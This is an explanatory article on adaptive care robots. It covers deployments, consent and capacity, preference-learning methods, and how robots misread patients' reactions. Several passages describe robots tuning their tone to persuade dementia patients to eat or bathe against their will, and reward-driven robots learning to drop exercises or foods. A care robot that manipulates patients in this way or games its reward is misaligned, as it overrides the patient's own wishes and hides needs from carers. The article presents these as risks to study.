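# Care robots that adapt to patients: safety, consent and the patient's own judgement

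## What is an adaptive care robot, and where are such robots used?

An adaptive care robot is a machine that helps care for a person and changes its behaviour according to data about that person. The data may be a spoken request, a score in a memory game, movement in the bathroom or the sound of chewing. The person receiving care, the patient, may be ill, old or disabled, and may be in a hospital, a care home or their own flat. Many care robots do not adapt, and some adapt only when an engineer changes a setting.

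The people who build care robots mostly say they are needed because there are too few carers. *WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that feed people, reports that around 3.5 million people in the United States need help with eating. Care robots are not new. *Assist-As-Needed* (2025), a paper on a robot that helps people with dementia manage their medicines, lists Pearl as one of its predecessors. Pearl was a "nursebot" with a touchscreen and synthetic speech that helped older adults find their way and reminded them to take their tablets.

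### Physically and socially assistive robots

Physically assistive robots support people through physical interaction. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021), a study of how to govern such machines, distinguishes partial help, where the robot is a supportive presence, from total help, where it performs the action for the user. Obi, a commercial feeding arm, gives total help by scooping food from a bowl and carrying the spoon to the user's mouth. Obi as sold is not adaptive because, as Padmanabha and colleagues point out, it follows manually programmed paths and does not adjust its motions to what the user does or where the food is.

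A socially assistive robot talks to people, prompts them or keeps them company, but doesn't provide physical care. The best-studied example in dementia care is probably Paro, a robotic seal that therapists use to calm people and encourage them to interact with others. Paro isn't adaptive in a strong sense, because it doesn't keep a model of the person holding it.

The two categories describe what a robot does for someone, so one machine can belong to both. The usual version of Stretch, a wheeled robot from the Californian firm Hello Robot, can use its gripper to fetch a water bottle and hold it while a person drinks through a straw. In the New Hampshire home described below, a Stretch mostly gives reminders.

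### What a robot can adapt

Four things about the robot may change, each affecting the patient differently. One is its manner, such as how fast it moves and how close it comes. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the risks of personalising robots for dementia care, gives speed and distance as examples of physical tailoring. Patients can sometimes adjust the robot's manner in plain language. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes a research feeding system called FEAST, in which the user says or types what to change and a language model turns the request into changes to the robot's "behaviour tree", the branching plan that determines its next action.

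Padmanabha and colleagues set out to adapt the timing of a feeding robot to its user. The user wears a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat. A trained model uses one-second slices of both signals to estimate how many seconds remain until the next bite, and the robot compares the estimate with a threshold. If the threshold is six seconds, the spoon moves forward when the estimate is four and stops when it is nine. The user sets the threshold on a scale from 1 to 5, so someone who likes to eat quickly can have the spoon come sooner.

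A robot may also adapt which tasks it does. In a University of New Hampshire project, one household's robot reminded a man to go for a walk with his wife when the temperature rose above 65 degrees Fahrenheit. Another household needed an alert instead, because the husband was recovering from a hip fracture and sometimes tried to get out of bed at night.

Robots can also adapt how they persuade patients. Kubota and colleagues describe robots that change their tone of voice to win back a distracted user, or adopt an encouraging personality if the patient responds better to it during therapy. Unlike a feeding robot slowing its spoon, this kind of adaptation works on the patient's will and changes what they agree to. Kubota and colleagues note that caregivers imagine using robots to get people with dementia to eat or bathe when they do not want to, and a robot that has found the tone that works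 on a given person would be good at this.

Adaptations also differ in how long they last. *From Long-Term HRI to Dementia Care* (Valentine, Šabanović and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of human-robot interaction (HRI) with older adults and sorted the robots by this measure. Most long-term deployments used robots with no model of the user. Some robots worked from a fixed profile, often filled in beforehand with a carer's help. Others adjusted during a session but carried nothing over to the next. Only a few kept a model of the person and updated it between sessions. One of these was Nadine, whose conversational memory spanned 29 sessions with cognitively impaired residents. The review found no published system that tracks a patient's progressive decline and adjusts its help to match, which is the kind of adaptation a family dealing with dementia would most want.

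### Machines in use in 2025 and 2026

In Durham, New Hampshire, a Stretch robot rolls out of a hallway several times a day and asks Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia, whether he wants to exercise now. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. The Associated Press described the arrangement in a May 2026 story, which ABC News published as *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times as *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes*. The robot costs nearly $30,000. Its care protocol, which hangs on the couple's wall, covers exercise, meals, medicines, washing and an evening routine. The washing prompts start only after he has entered the bathroom.

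The robot in the University of New Hampshire's dementia care project can be adapted in which tasks it helps with and when, and people do most of the adapting. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025), the university's own account of its pilots, quotes the computer scientist Momotaz Begum saying that her team finds out what support each participant wants and then alters the software to provide it. Her colleague Sajay Arthanat adds that in some cases the system can recognise patterns and start helping unprompted. *Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care*, a student poster by Downs from the project, describes one routine. If the patient stands at the microwave for a set number of seconds, the system treats this as confusion, and the robot drives over and plays a video on how to use the microwave. Somebody wrote this rule in advance,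 and a patient who was just waiting for food to heat would also trigger it. The robot, which Begum called "a research prototype maintained by graduate students", was piloted with five families for about six months each, and one had finished by November 2025.

Lovot, from the Japanese firm Groove X, is a knee-high robot on wheels that flaps its arms and makes baby-like noises. In February 2026 it began work in Singapore care centres alongside a second robot, Kebbi, in a six-month study of around 70 seniors at four sites. The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* reports that Lovot can recognise faces and vary its reactions with each senior's expression and tone of voice, which means it adapts its manner to the person. The maker goes further in LOVOT's *Frequently asked questions*, which says that each unit develops its own character through the people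 it lives with, and that even the engineers cannot easily predict all of its reactions. This is part of the charm in a pet, but a care home would have to ask which reactions are hard to predict.

An earlier 12-week trial of Lovot in Singapore, with 105 seniors and 66 children, found that the seniors' quality of life and happiness improved, according to Temasek Foundation's *First-of-its-kind Singapore study shows AI social robots improve well-being across generations*. The foundation supported the trial, and its release mentions no comparison group, so the gains may be partly due to novelty or extra attention from staff. That possibility is worth taking seriously because a 415-participant trial of Paro, summarised by Valentine and colleagues, found that the robot improved engagement but had only a minor advantage over a plush toy.

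Norbert comes closest to the popular picture of a robot nurse. It has a teddy bear's face, goes from room to room in nursing facilities and takes vital signs without touching anyone. Its maker, Norbert Health (2026), supplies the sensing and conversation software and runs it on other firms' robots. Infobae, reporting a talk by the company's Anna Oh, says that Norbert identifies patients, addresses them by name, returns their nods and smiles, and brings up things they mentioned on earlier visits, such as a cat called Lucy. If it works as she described, Norbert stores information about patients between visits, which few of the robots in Valentine and colleagues' review did. According to the article, programmers also added Spanish so that Norbert could keep a lonely patient company, after staff noticed her crying.

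Norbert Health says that its robots have seen hundreds of patients a day since August 2025 and that 96% of patients accept them. These figures come from the company's announcement that it had raised $14 million, which does not define acceptance. They show that the product is in commercial use, but they are weak evidence of how well patients accept it and no evidence that its adaptive features benefit them. Similar caution applies to Robin, a talking robot programmed to act like a little girl, which Fortune (2025) reported was in 30 US health care facilities, including nursing homes and children's wards.

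Independent research is more careful and much smaller. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) put a robot that leads mental exercises into the homes of nine people with dementia for a week. Participants completed nearly half of the scheduled sessions, which the researchers say is more than is usual in carer-led programmes. Padmanabha and colleagues trained their feeding model on 14 people without impairments and tested it on 15 more, then on two people with motor impairments in their own homes. *Assist-As-Needed* reports results from healthy adults and people involved in dementia care, not from patients taking their own medicines.

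Judging by the deployments reported in the press, most hospital robots carry goods and do not touch patients. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that Relay robots carry specimens, medicines and equipment at a Florida hospital, and that Arrive AI's machines take specimens to the laboratory for an Indiana health system. It also reports that NEURA Robotics has just launched a robot that moves only empty beds.

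SoftBank Robotics America (2026) reports that over 100 of its robots clean floors in nearly 100 American housing communities for older people. Robots that touch people are rarer. The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’* describes three massage robots at an eldercare centre in Beijing that opened in March 2026. They use cameras to find the right points on bodies of different shapes and sizes, so they adapt to the patient's anatomy, which is easier to observe than her wishes.

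### Preference, consent, capacity and autonomy

A stated preference is something a patient says or deliberately signals, as when Brian Marquis answers "yes" to exercise. An inferred preference is the robot's estimate of what a patient wants, based on reactions, past choices or data about similar people. Kubota and colleagues describe, for example, a robot that notes which songs drew a good response and picks new music accordingly. Stated preferences can change. One man in the New Hampshire pilots at first liked the idea of a daily reminder to wear proper shoes on his walk, then found it intrusive because he already knew which shoes to wear.

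Informed consent is agreement by someone who knows what they are agreeing to, understands it and is free to refuse. Choo Poh Choo, an 80-year-old with dementia at one of the Singapore centres, told reporters that when she talks to Lovot, she doesn't have to worry about her words reaching other people. The study collects data partly through cameras inside the robots. A camera doesn't necessarily reveal what people tell the robot, but someone who thinks of the robot as a discreet listener may welcome its company without having the camera in mind.

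Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at a particular time. Legal tests for it vary, but timing matters everywhere because many people with dementia become more confused late in the day. A patient may be able to make a decision at breakfast that she cannot make at supper. She may also be able to choose her lunch but not to judge a data agreement.

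"Autonomy" has two meanings that are easy to confuse in this field. In ethics it is a person's ability to live by her own decisions. In engineering it is the degree to which a machine works without a human operator, which is what Arthanat means by "fully autonomous robots" in people's homes. Greater machine autonomy can reduce a patient's autonomy if a robot that needs no instructions leaves her few occasions to give any. It can also increase the patient's autonomy, as it seems to have done for Marquis, who used to forget to wash his face and said that the prompts had "set me free almost".

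### The turned head

A robot is feeding a woman who cannot use her arms. She can speak, and nobody doubts that she can make her own decisions. As the spoon approaches her mouth, she turns her head away. She may be full, in pain, distracted by someone at the door, or about to say something.

Human carers also struggle to interpret a patient turning their head away. *A qualitative study of professional caregivers' perceptions*, on mealtimes in dementia wards, classes this movement as "aversive behaviour", along with spitting out food and keeping the mouth shut, and cites earlier research in which nurses reacted to such behaviour in different ways. *Understanding mealtime behavioral problems in nursing home residents living with dementia* gives several causes of mealtime problems, including loss of appetite, being busy with something else, tiredness, an altered sensation in the mouth and being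 unable to explain any of this. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* discusses a case in which a patient may be refusing food because of unrecognised pain, and the misreading of her refusal leads to her early death.

Those studies concern people with dementia, many of whom cannot say what is wrong. The woman in the example can, if someone or something asks her. If she is full, the meal should end. If she is in pain, the robot should stop and call a person. If she is distracted, it should wait, and if she wants to speak, it should move the spoon out of her way. The controls that Padmanabha and colleagues built have two commands, proceed and stop. Stopping is a sound response in all four cases for the first few seconds. After that, the right response depends on the cause, and the motion sensor on her glasses may have registered much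 the same movement in each case. The throat microphone can help identify that she wants to speak, but only once she has started talking.

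## How does a robot learn what a patient prefers?

The sensor on the woman's glasses can help a feeding robot decide when to stop, but it can't show how fast she likes the spoon to move, which side it should come from, or whether she wants a warning first. She could set all of this herself, which roboticists call customisation. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) points out that customisation takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, confidence or technical skill to adjust the settings. Preference learning shifts some of that work to the robot, which estimates what she wants from evidence she provides.

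Most of these methods assign a score, called a utility or reward, to each action the robot could take. A higher score means that the patient likes the action more. Nobody can observe the scores directly. To make them easier to estimate, the robot usually describes each movement by a few features, such as speed and distance, and treats the score as a weighted sum of those features. Learning a preference then means finding the weights. The methods differ mainly in the evidence they use, and therefore in what the patient has to do.

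### Ratings and comparisons

The simplest method is a questionnaire in which the patient chooses a level for each setting, such as a slow, medium or fast approach. This takes little time, but it assumes that she and the programmer mean the same thing by "slow", that she can judge a speed in advance, and that the questions cover what matters to her. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), a study of people with paralysis, reports that researchers moved from ratings to comparisons because of disagreement over words like "slow".

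In a pairwise comparison, the patient sees two versions of a movement and picks the one she prefers. The usual way to turn such choices into utilities is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(uA) / (exp(uA) + exp(uB))

Here uA and uB are the utilities of the two options, exp is the exponential function, and P is the probability that the patient picks A. Suppose she compares a slow approach (A) with a fast one (B) ten times and picks the slow one eight times. The estimated probabilities of picking A and B are then 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominator and leaves exp(uA − uB) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the difference in utility is ln 4, or about 1.39. Her choices determine only this difference, since utilities of 1.39 and 0 fit them as well as 101.39 and 100.

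The robot can use the number to predict choices the patient has not yet made. If she picks slow over medium eight times in ten, and medium over fast eight times in ten, the two differences add up to 2.77. The odds of her picking slow over fast are then 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, so the robot does not need to ask her.

That saving depends on what the formula assumes about noise. It treats the two times she picked the fast approach as random variation, which it assumes is more common the closer two options are in utility. But she may have picked fast twice because she was hungry, in which case those choices were the most informative of the ten. The standard method also treats each choice as independent, so it doesn't account for her being tired by the fortieth answer or startled by a movement a minute earlier. Ten choices are also a small sample. A patient with no preference would pick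 the slow approach eight or more times in about one of every 18 such tests.

The formula also assumes consistency. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must tend to prefer A to C, so no set of utilities can describe someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Simple models can also fail to capture a user's preferences. In an example from Shankar and colleagues, a user may like a fast robot better than a slow one and a silent robot better than a talkative one, yet strongly dislike a robot that is both fast and silent, because it could startle her.

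The problem in this example comes from adding up features. If speed and silence each get one point, the weighted sum makes the fast, silent robot her favourite, with two. Bradley–Terry can represent her preferences if every combination has its own utility, say 1 for fast and talkative, 1 for slow and silent, and −2 for fast and silent. But the robot then has to learn about each combination separately, and three settings with three levels each make 27 combinations and 351 possible pairs. A method called label ranking also allows circular preferences, because it treats every comparison as a separate fact, but it requires the robot to ask about every pair.

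### Choosing which movements to show

A robot can ask fewer questions if it picks them well. One common strategy, maximising information gain, is to choose the question whose answer should most reduce the robot's uncertainty. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving through Interaction* that when the robot has nearly worked out what someone likes, the most informative options are those its current estimate can't separate, and these tend to score close to zero by the person's own taste. A patient may therefore see no improvement in the movements she is shown even as the robot's estimate gets better, and she could reasonably conclude that her answers make no difference.

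Another method, CMA-ES, samples movements around its current best guess and shifts the guess towards the ones the user ranks highly. The movements get better, but they look alike, so users find them hard to rank and make more mistakes. Dennler and colleagues combined the two methods in an algorithm called CMA-ES-IG. It samples movements as CMA-ES does, groups similar ones and shows the user the centre of each group, so the options are close to the best guess but visibly different.

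A convenience sample of 14 university students, aged 19 to 32, tested CMA-ES-IG. They ranked three movements at a time to teach a robot arm to hand over a marker, a cup and a spoon, and to teach a small tabletop robot to express happiness, sadness and anger. On a scale from 0 to 8, they scored CMA-ES-IG at 5.18 for adapting to them, compared with 4.69 for CMA-ES and 4.48 for information gain. They also found CMA-ES-IG easier to use than CMA-ES, though not significantly easier than information gain. When they ranked the three methods from 0 (worst) to 2 (best), CMA-ES-IG averaged 1.48, CMA-ES 0.89 and information gain 0.63.

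These are opinions about the teaching process. A real person's true weights are unknown, so Dennler and colleagues measured accuracy with simulated users whose preferences they had set themselves. Information gain was more accurate when four or eight features described a movement, and CMA-ES-IG was more accurate with 16 or 32. The human participants ranked movements by dragging boxes around a screen, which many people who need a robot arm couldn't do. The researchers say that gaze trackers, sip-and-puff devices and voice commands still need testing.

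### Inferring wishes from behaviour

Some methods infer preferences from what the patient does, without asking questions. In inverse reinforcement learning, the robot observes a person's behaviour and looks for the reward that would make it sensible. *Assistive Healthcare Robotics and Preference Learning*, a thesis by Woodworth (2020), explains two weaknesses of the basic method. The method assumes that people act optimally, which they don't. It also can't identify a single reward, because infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. One possible explanation is always that the person doesn't care what happens, since someone with no preferences could do anything.

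Woodworth looks for a reward under which the observed behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by a clear margin, with some allowance for imperfect choices. The thesis also separates a person's own tastes from the advice they have received, which matters in therapy. The total reward for a task is θ + kR, where R is the therapist's goal, k is how much that goal motivates the person, and θ is whatever they prefer regardless of the task.

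To test this, a robot led exercise sessions about twice a day for a working week. The four participants were aged 20 to 24, had no relevant health problems, and chose among 16 exercises after reading a physiotherapist's advice. The algorithm predicted the length of the next session more accurately as it processed data from more sessions. It also identified one participant's preference for standing and for exercising their back. These results make the method plausible, but a test on four healthy young people can't show how well it works for patients.

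A person can also teach by demonstrating the task or pushing the robot's arm when it goes wrong. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) combines both with rankings in a single estimate of the reward. It reports that this approach learned more accurately than methods using only some of these sources, particularly when the task was new or unexpected. The woman in the feeding example can't push anything, so this natural way of correcting a robot isn't available to her.

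Illness creates a further problem for learning from behaviour. If a man always takes the cup from the lower shelf, he may prefer that cup, or he may be unable to reach the other one. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) uses this distinction by comparing the tasks a person does alone with the tasks they ask a robot to do. The person does nothing extra, but has to live and talk in front of a camera and a microphone.

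In the home version, a vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, rates each task on 15 demands, including reaching overhead, bending, grip strength and memory. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) then learns from the past seven days which demands go with requests for help. When the person says something vague, such as "help me with the laundry", the system lists possible tasks and scores each for relevance and preference. It multiplies the two scores and offers the highest-scoring tasks, and the person chooses. A task with a relevance of 0.9 and a preference of 0.3 would score 0.27 and rank below one with 0.6 and 0.8, which would score 0.48.

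Aliasghari and Nejat tested three home scenarios on video, ten times each. In each scenario, the user asked for help only with one kind of task: reaching high, bending down or lifting heavy things. At least one of the top two suggestions both matched this pattern and helped with the laundry in nine of the reaching trials and all of the bending and lifting trials. When they removed the preference score, neither suggestion matched the pattern in seven of the reaching trials and six of the lifting trials. Generating the suggestions took about a minute on average. A faster setting took 20 to 24 seconds but succeeded less often, in eight reaching trials, all ten bending trials and seven lifting trials.

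They also ran the system on a physical robot at a university reception desk, with a member of the research team as the receptionist. They leave user studies to future work, so the results show only that the system can find a clean pattern that its designers put there. Real requests may be messier. The system also learns that someone asks for help with high shelves, but not why. A woman with a sore shoulder may want that help for a week, while a man recovering from a stroke may ask for it on a bad day and otherwise want to practice reaching for things himself.

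### Trial, error and reactions

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot tries an action, receives a score, called a reward, and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher scores over time. In care, the score can come from the patient's reactions, so she doesn't have to answer questions or demonstrate anything. Woodworth describes a study by Broekens in which a learning program used an observer's facial expression as an additional reward and learned faster, though only in a simplified setting.

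*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) uses decoded brain signals, rather than visible reactions, as the reward for a simulated robot arm that moves objects around obstacles. The arm learned better than one with only a sparse reward and about as well as one with a detailed reward written by hand. This approach could eventually suit people who can neither speak nor move, but feeding a person is very different from picking up objects in a simulation.

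All these designs treat a patient's reaction as a judgement of what the robot has just done, but people don't always use feedback that way. In research by Thomaz and colleagues that Woodworth summarises, people teaching a robot also rewarded what they expected it to do next, in order to guide it. A patient who says "good" as the spoon starts moving may be encouraging the robot, while the robot records that she likes the speed.

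The designer also has to decide which reactions count. Stolarz, Mitrevski and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based personalisation of robot behaviour for robot-assisted therapy*, compared rewards based on a user's engagement and on their performance in the activity, and found that the choice had an important effect on what the robot could do. Reinforcement learning favours behaviour that raises the reward, and the reward reflects the designer's assumptions about what the patient wants. A robot rewarded for holding a patient's attention may therefore learn to avoid a dull exercise, even if that exercise is the purpose of the session.

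### From speech to rules

Patients who can talk can also say what they think, as users of the FEAST feeding system do. Shankar and colleagues studied whether such remarks could replace questionnaires and comparisons. Their study is especially relevant because the participants were people who might use such a robot.

Ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, seven women and three men with an average age of 45, watched videos of a Stretch robot fetching things in a kitchen and bringing them to a wheelchair user. They then gave their preferences for its speed, how often it announced what it was doing, and how close it came. Each person used three methods in a varied order.

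| Method | What the participant did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each setting in seven situations | 4 min 10 s on average |
| Pairwise comparison | Picked the better of two versions, up to 153 times | Stopped at 30 min, after about 41 comparisons |
| Free comment | Spoke or typed a reaction to each phase of the task | 6 min 16 s on average |

At that pace, all 153 comparisons would have taken almost two hours. Free comments were less tiring than comparisons on every measure of workload. Participants also found commenting less demanding mentally and physically than the questionnaire, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher. Shankar and colleagues attribute this to one participant who was exhausted from doing the comparisons just before, and the difference reverses without that person. With only ten participants, I would treat commenting and the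 questionnaire as about equal in effort.

 The stronger argument for comments is that somebody has to write a new questionnaire for every new thing a robot can do.

The harder part is turning a comment into instructions. Take a remark like "that scared me, it's too fast!" A direct translation would make the robot slow whenever it approaches, but the person may have minded the speed only when the robot came from one side. In early tests, direct translation produced serious logical errors, so Shankar and colleagues split the work into three steps:

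1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the comments alongside the person's medical background and a description of each phase of the task. It sorts them using a standard framework from occupational therapy, then writes down a default setting, any exceptions and a reason for each. One example keeps the robot at a medium distance by default but further away when it approaches the user's side, because the user felt uncomfortable with it in their personal space.
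2. The model turns these statements into decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that end in a setting. The robot's ordinary software can follow them within its usual physical limits.
3. Because a language model gives different answers on different runs, the system repeats the process ten times. A second model, GPT-5.1, scores the ten versions and selects the best. If none gets a perfect score, a person has to review them.

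In a blind review, three occupational therapists rated the results on five-point scales. All three scores were within a point of each other for 93.3% of the items about the model's reasoning, and agreement on the final rules was 90%. These figures measure how similar the scores were, not how high, but Shankar and colleagues also report that the therapists found the rules safe and true to what the users had said. The therapists' complaints included some misused terminology and a failure to adjust settings from the diagnosis alone, before the user had commented. The second complaint is debatable, since a robot that slows down for everyone who has had a stroke is not adapting to what each patient prefers.

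The participants mostly agreed that the rules suited them and said they would be willing to use the robot. But they were judging written rules that no robot had yet carried out. The researchers cite evidence that people react similarly to videos and live robots when the task is simple. They deliberately left out feeding and direct handovers, where that evidence is least likely to apply. The participants scored an average of 33.9 out of 35 for communication and social cognition, and all could speak or type. Many people with dementia would be unable to give this kind of feedback.

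The automated judge checks only the structure of a tree. Each question must concern one observable fact, the branches must be distinct and every path must end in a permitted setting. The judge was 96.94% accurate on 360 trees with deliberately varied faults. It is instructed to ignore clinical logic, so it could give full marks to a well-formed tree that made the robot speed up towards the person it had frightened. In the study, two experts traced all 42 of the model's statements into the trees and found no errors, but the system itself calls for a human only when the structure is faulty.

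### The first day, and the cost of experiments

All these methods need evidence about the patient, and a new patient has not provided any. Engineers call this the cold-start problem. *StARS* (2026), a paper on socially appropriate robot behaviour, notes that many personalisation methods assume a dense history of interactions or immediate feedback, and argues for using patterns shared across users. *Reimagining Social Robots as Recommender Systems* (2026) similarly describes a robot that starts with group information, such as age, gender and cultural background, and learns individual tastes as feedback accumulates.

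*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from other people's data which preferences tend to go together, then asks a new user the questions whose answers reveal most about their other preferences. Its predictions matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for reinforcement learning, which needed from 2.5 to more than 15 times as many interactions. However, the system personalises the answers of language models, where a wrong guess usually does less harm than it could in a care robot.

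Data from other patients works least well for a patient who is unlike them. Suppose 95% of similar patients prefer a slow approach, and that everyone picks their preferred speed eight times in ten. The robot starts with odds of 19 to 1 that a new patient prefers slow. Each time she picks fast, the odds fall by a factor of four, to 4.75, then 1.19, then 0.30, so she has to pick fast three times before the robot considers fast more likely. If she can give one clear signal per meal, that takes a day. Andriella and colleagues warn more generally that systems built around an "average" user can hide individual differences and reproduce biases in their data.

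A robot has to test even a good first guess, because if it always does what currently seems best, it will never discover that the patient would prefer something else. It therefore sometimes has to try an option that it expects her to like less, which is called exploration. When a music service explores, the listener can skip the song, but a feeding robot explores by bringing the spoon in faster, or at another angle, towards someone who may be unable to move away. In the simulations by Dennler and colleagues, each artificial user ranked four movements in each of 30 rounds, a total of 120 movements, which would take several meals if each were a spoonful.

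Good trials don't make up for the harm from a bad one. One blow to the teeth may be enough to make a patient refuse the robot. Fear also makes the data less reliable, because a patient who has just been startled may reject the next movement whatever its speed, and the robot would record that as evidence about the speed.

Researchers therefore do much of the experimenting away from the patient. Stolarz and colleagues tried training their therapy robot on a learned model of a user, transferring behaviour from one group of users to another, and using feedback from experts. They found that transfer made learning much faster. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (2025) presents a simulator in which robots can practise dementia care. Dennler and colleagues took their handovers from a stored set of movements that already worked, and Shankar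 and colleagues used video.

These measures protect the patient by using a substitute for her, but none of them can show how hard a spoon may press on her lip before it hurts. The robot has to learn that from her. It can do this more safely if it starts from a setting she has already accepted and changes it in small steps, though it will then learn more slowly.

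## How can a robot misread a patient's reactions?

Suppose the woman in the feeding example turns her head as the spoon approaches, and the robot records that she dislikes a fast approach. The camera may have misjudged the movement. She may have turned for a reason unrelated to speed, or her dislike may have passed by the next morning. The robot's software may have learnt what a turned head means from people whose bodies work differently from hers. She may also turn away only because this robot has hurried her at every meal. A better camera would help only with the misjudged movement.

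### When the sensor is wrong

Software that reads faces usually starts by locating landmarks, fixed points such as the corners of the mouth and the edges of the eyelids. If the points are in the wrong place, any pain or emotion score based on them is unreliable. Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, tested seven landmark programs on photographs of 86 older adults, 42 of whom had dementia and lived in long-term care. The photographs came from videos in which the participants first lay still and then moved with the help of a physiotherapist, who was looking for painful areas, so they include expressions that a care robot needs to recognise. A program succeeded on a photograph if its average error was at most 5% of the face's diagonal.

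All seven programs did worse on the participants with dementia. FAN-2D succeeded on 81.5% of the photographs of people without dementia and 61.9% of the photographs of people with it, and no program got above 72% for the dementia group. The gap was wider around the mouth, eyes and nose, where pain shows, than around the jaw and brows. The pictures used for training may be part of the reason. Three of the standard collections came from Flickr and web searches, and most of the people in them are young and look happy or neutral.

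The researchers then retrained some of the programs on faces from the same group of older adults and tested them on people whose faces were not used in the training. The retrained version of FAN-2D succeeded on 96.0% of photographs of people without dementia and 90.2% of those of people with it. Asgarian and colleagues conclude that retraining improves results for everyone but cannot close the gap between the groups. FAN-2D's gap shrank from about 20 percentage points to 6, but failures went from about twice as common in the dementia group to about two and a half times as common. Retraining would still help a patient with dementia a great deal, since the failure rate for that group fell from 38% to 10%.

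The original FAN-2D had even more trouble with photographs taken from the side. It succeeded on 35.2% of those showing people without dementia and 26.2% of those showing people with dementia, using a smaller set of facial points. So when the woman turns away from the spoon, the software is likely to lose track of her face just as she is reacting.

Kubota and colleagues warn that ready-made face analysis is significantly less accurate for people with dementia, citing Taati and colleagues' earlier study of the same photographs. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior*, a review, cites Taati's results as a sign that biased software probably affects pain detection too. Both studies date from 2019, so they don't show how accurate a product is now. But they give a care home reason to ask whether the maker tested the product on people with dementia, and how often it failed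 on them.

Finding landmarks is only the first step, and later steps add more errors. *AI revolution in healthcare and medicine and the (re-)emergence of inequalities* describes an analysis of four emotion-detection systems, all of which were least accurate on older adults. Stroke can cause a different problem by weakening one side of the face. In *Human vs. Machine Learning Based Detection of Facial Weakness Using Video Analysis*, an algorithm matched trained paramedics in accuracy and in detecting weakness, but it correctly cleared only 88% of the faces without weakness, while the paramedics cleared 99%. That algorithm was designed to detect weakness, not emotions. A robot that detects emotions and has no record of the patient's stroke could misread her permanently drooping mouth as displeasure at everything.

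Kubota and colleagues describe how such errors affect carers who rely on automatic alerts. If the system misses a patient's agitation, the carer may find out only after the patient has become distressed, withdrawn or hurt. False alarms cause the carer needless stress, and the carer gradually stops reacting to them and may be unprepared for a real episode.

### Why most alarms can be false

False alarms can outnumber true ones even when a detector is good. Suppose a detector raises an alarm for 90% of distressed readings (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of calm ones (its specificity). If it takes 1,000 readings of a patient who is distressed in 5% of them, it would raise about 45 true alarms and 95 false ones.

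| | Distressed | Calm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms (32%) are correct, because there are 19 calm readings for every distressed one. The detector misreads 10% of the calm readings, and those errors produce more alarms than the distressed readings do. If the maker had tested the same detector on equal numbers of distressed and calm readings, 90% of its alarms would have been correct. The maker could honestly quote that figure, even though about two in three alarms in a care home would be false.

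A carer who hears an alarm can go and look. A robot that learns from alarms may have nobody to correct it, and what it learns depends on where the false alarms fall. Suppose that the 1,000 readings are mouthfuls of food:

- 200 are toast, which the patient loves. Chewing it screws up her face, and the detector raises 60 false alarms.
- 100 are ice cream. Half of them hurt a bad tooth, and the detector catches 45 of those 50.
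- The other 700 are food that causes her no trouble, with 35 false alarms.

These add up to the same 140 alarms. If the robot loses a point for each alarm, it loses an average of 0.30 points per mouthful of toast, 0.45 per mouthful of ice cream and 0.05 per mouthful of anything else. The robot will learn to avoid both toast and ice cream. She loses the toast because of how her face moves when she chews. Leaving out the ice cream spares her some pain, but it also stops the alarms that were evidence she needs a dentist.

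When a robot waits for a second alarm before acting, the second reading will often repeat the first one's mistake, because toast makes the patient screw up her face every time. If the errors were independent, 81% of double alarms would be right, although the detector would catch only about 40 of the 50 distressed readings. A different kind of evidence, such as asking her, would help more than a second look at her face.

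### When the reaction is real but isn't a preference

A robot can correctly detect a wince and still misread what it means. Asgarian and colleagues' training data includes the faces of people with shoulder injuries, filmed while they moved the injured arm. They were in pain, but most of them presumably wanted to regain the use of their shoulder. A therapy robot that treated each wince as a sign of dislike would gradually drop the exercises that work the injured joint, and would record the patient as growing happier.

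Startle is a reflex and can occur before a person has formed an opinion. Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer*, had a robot arm offer carrots to six people. They tended to move back instinctively when the arm came from above, near the face, and leaned in when it came from below. In this study, their opinions matched the reflex. When asked about the movements they had ranked low, they said that the robot should have come from underneath or that they disliked having it close to their face.

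The same experiment also shows how a person's reactions can differ from what they want. One version of the robot planned its path only for comfort, keeping the arm low and out of the space around the face. Another balanced comfort against how much of the carrot ended up in the mouth. The participants ranked the balanced version significantly higher, because they wanted to eat the carrot as well as feel at ease. A robot that learnt only from flinches would probably resemble the comfort-only version. With six participants this is modest evidence, but the reasoning extends easily to other kinds of care, since many people flinch at a toothbrush or an eye drop and still want the result.

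A robot can mistake tiredness for dislike. A patient who slows down after twenty minutes may be tired from chewing, but the robot will treat this as a reaction to whatever she was eating at the time. If it always serves the meat first and the vegetables last, it may conclude that she dislikes vegetables.

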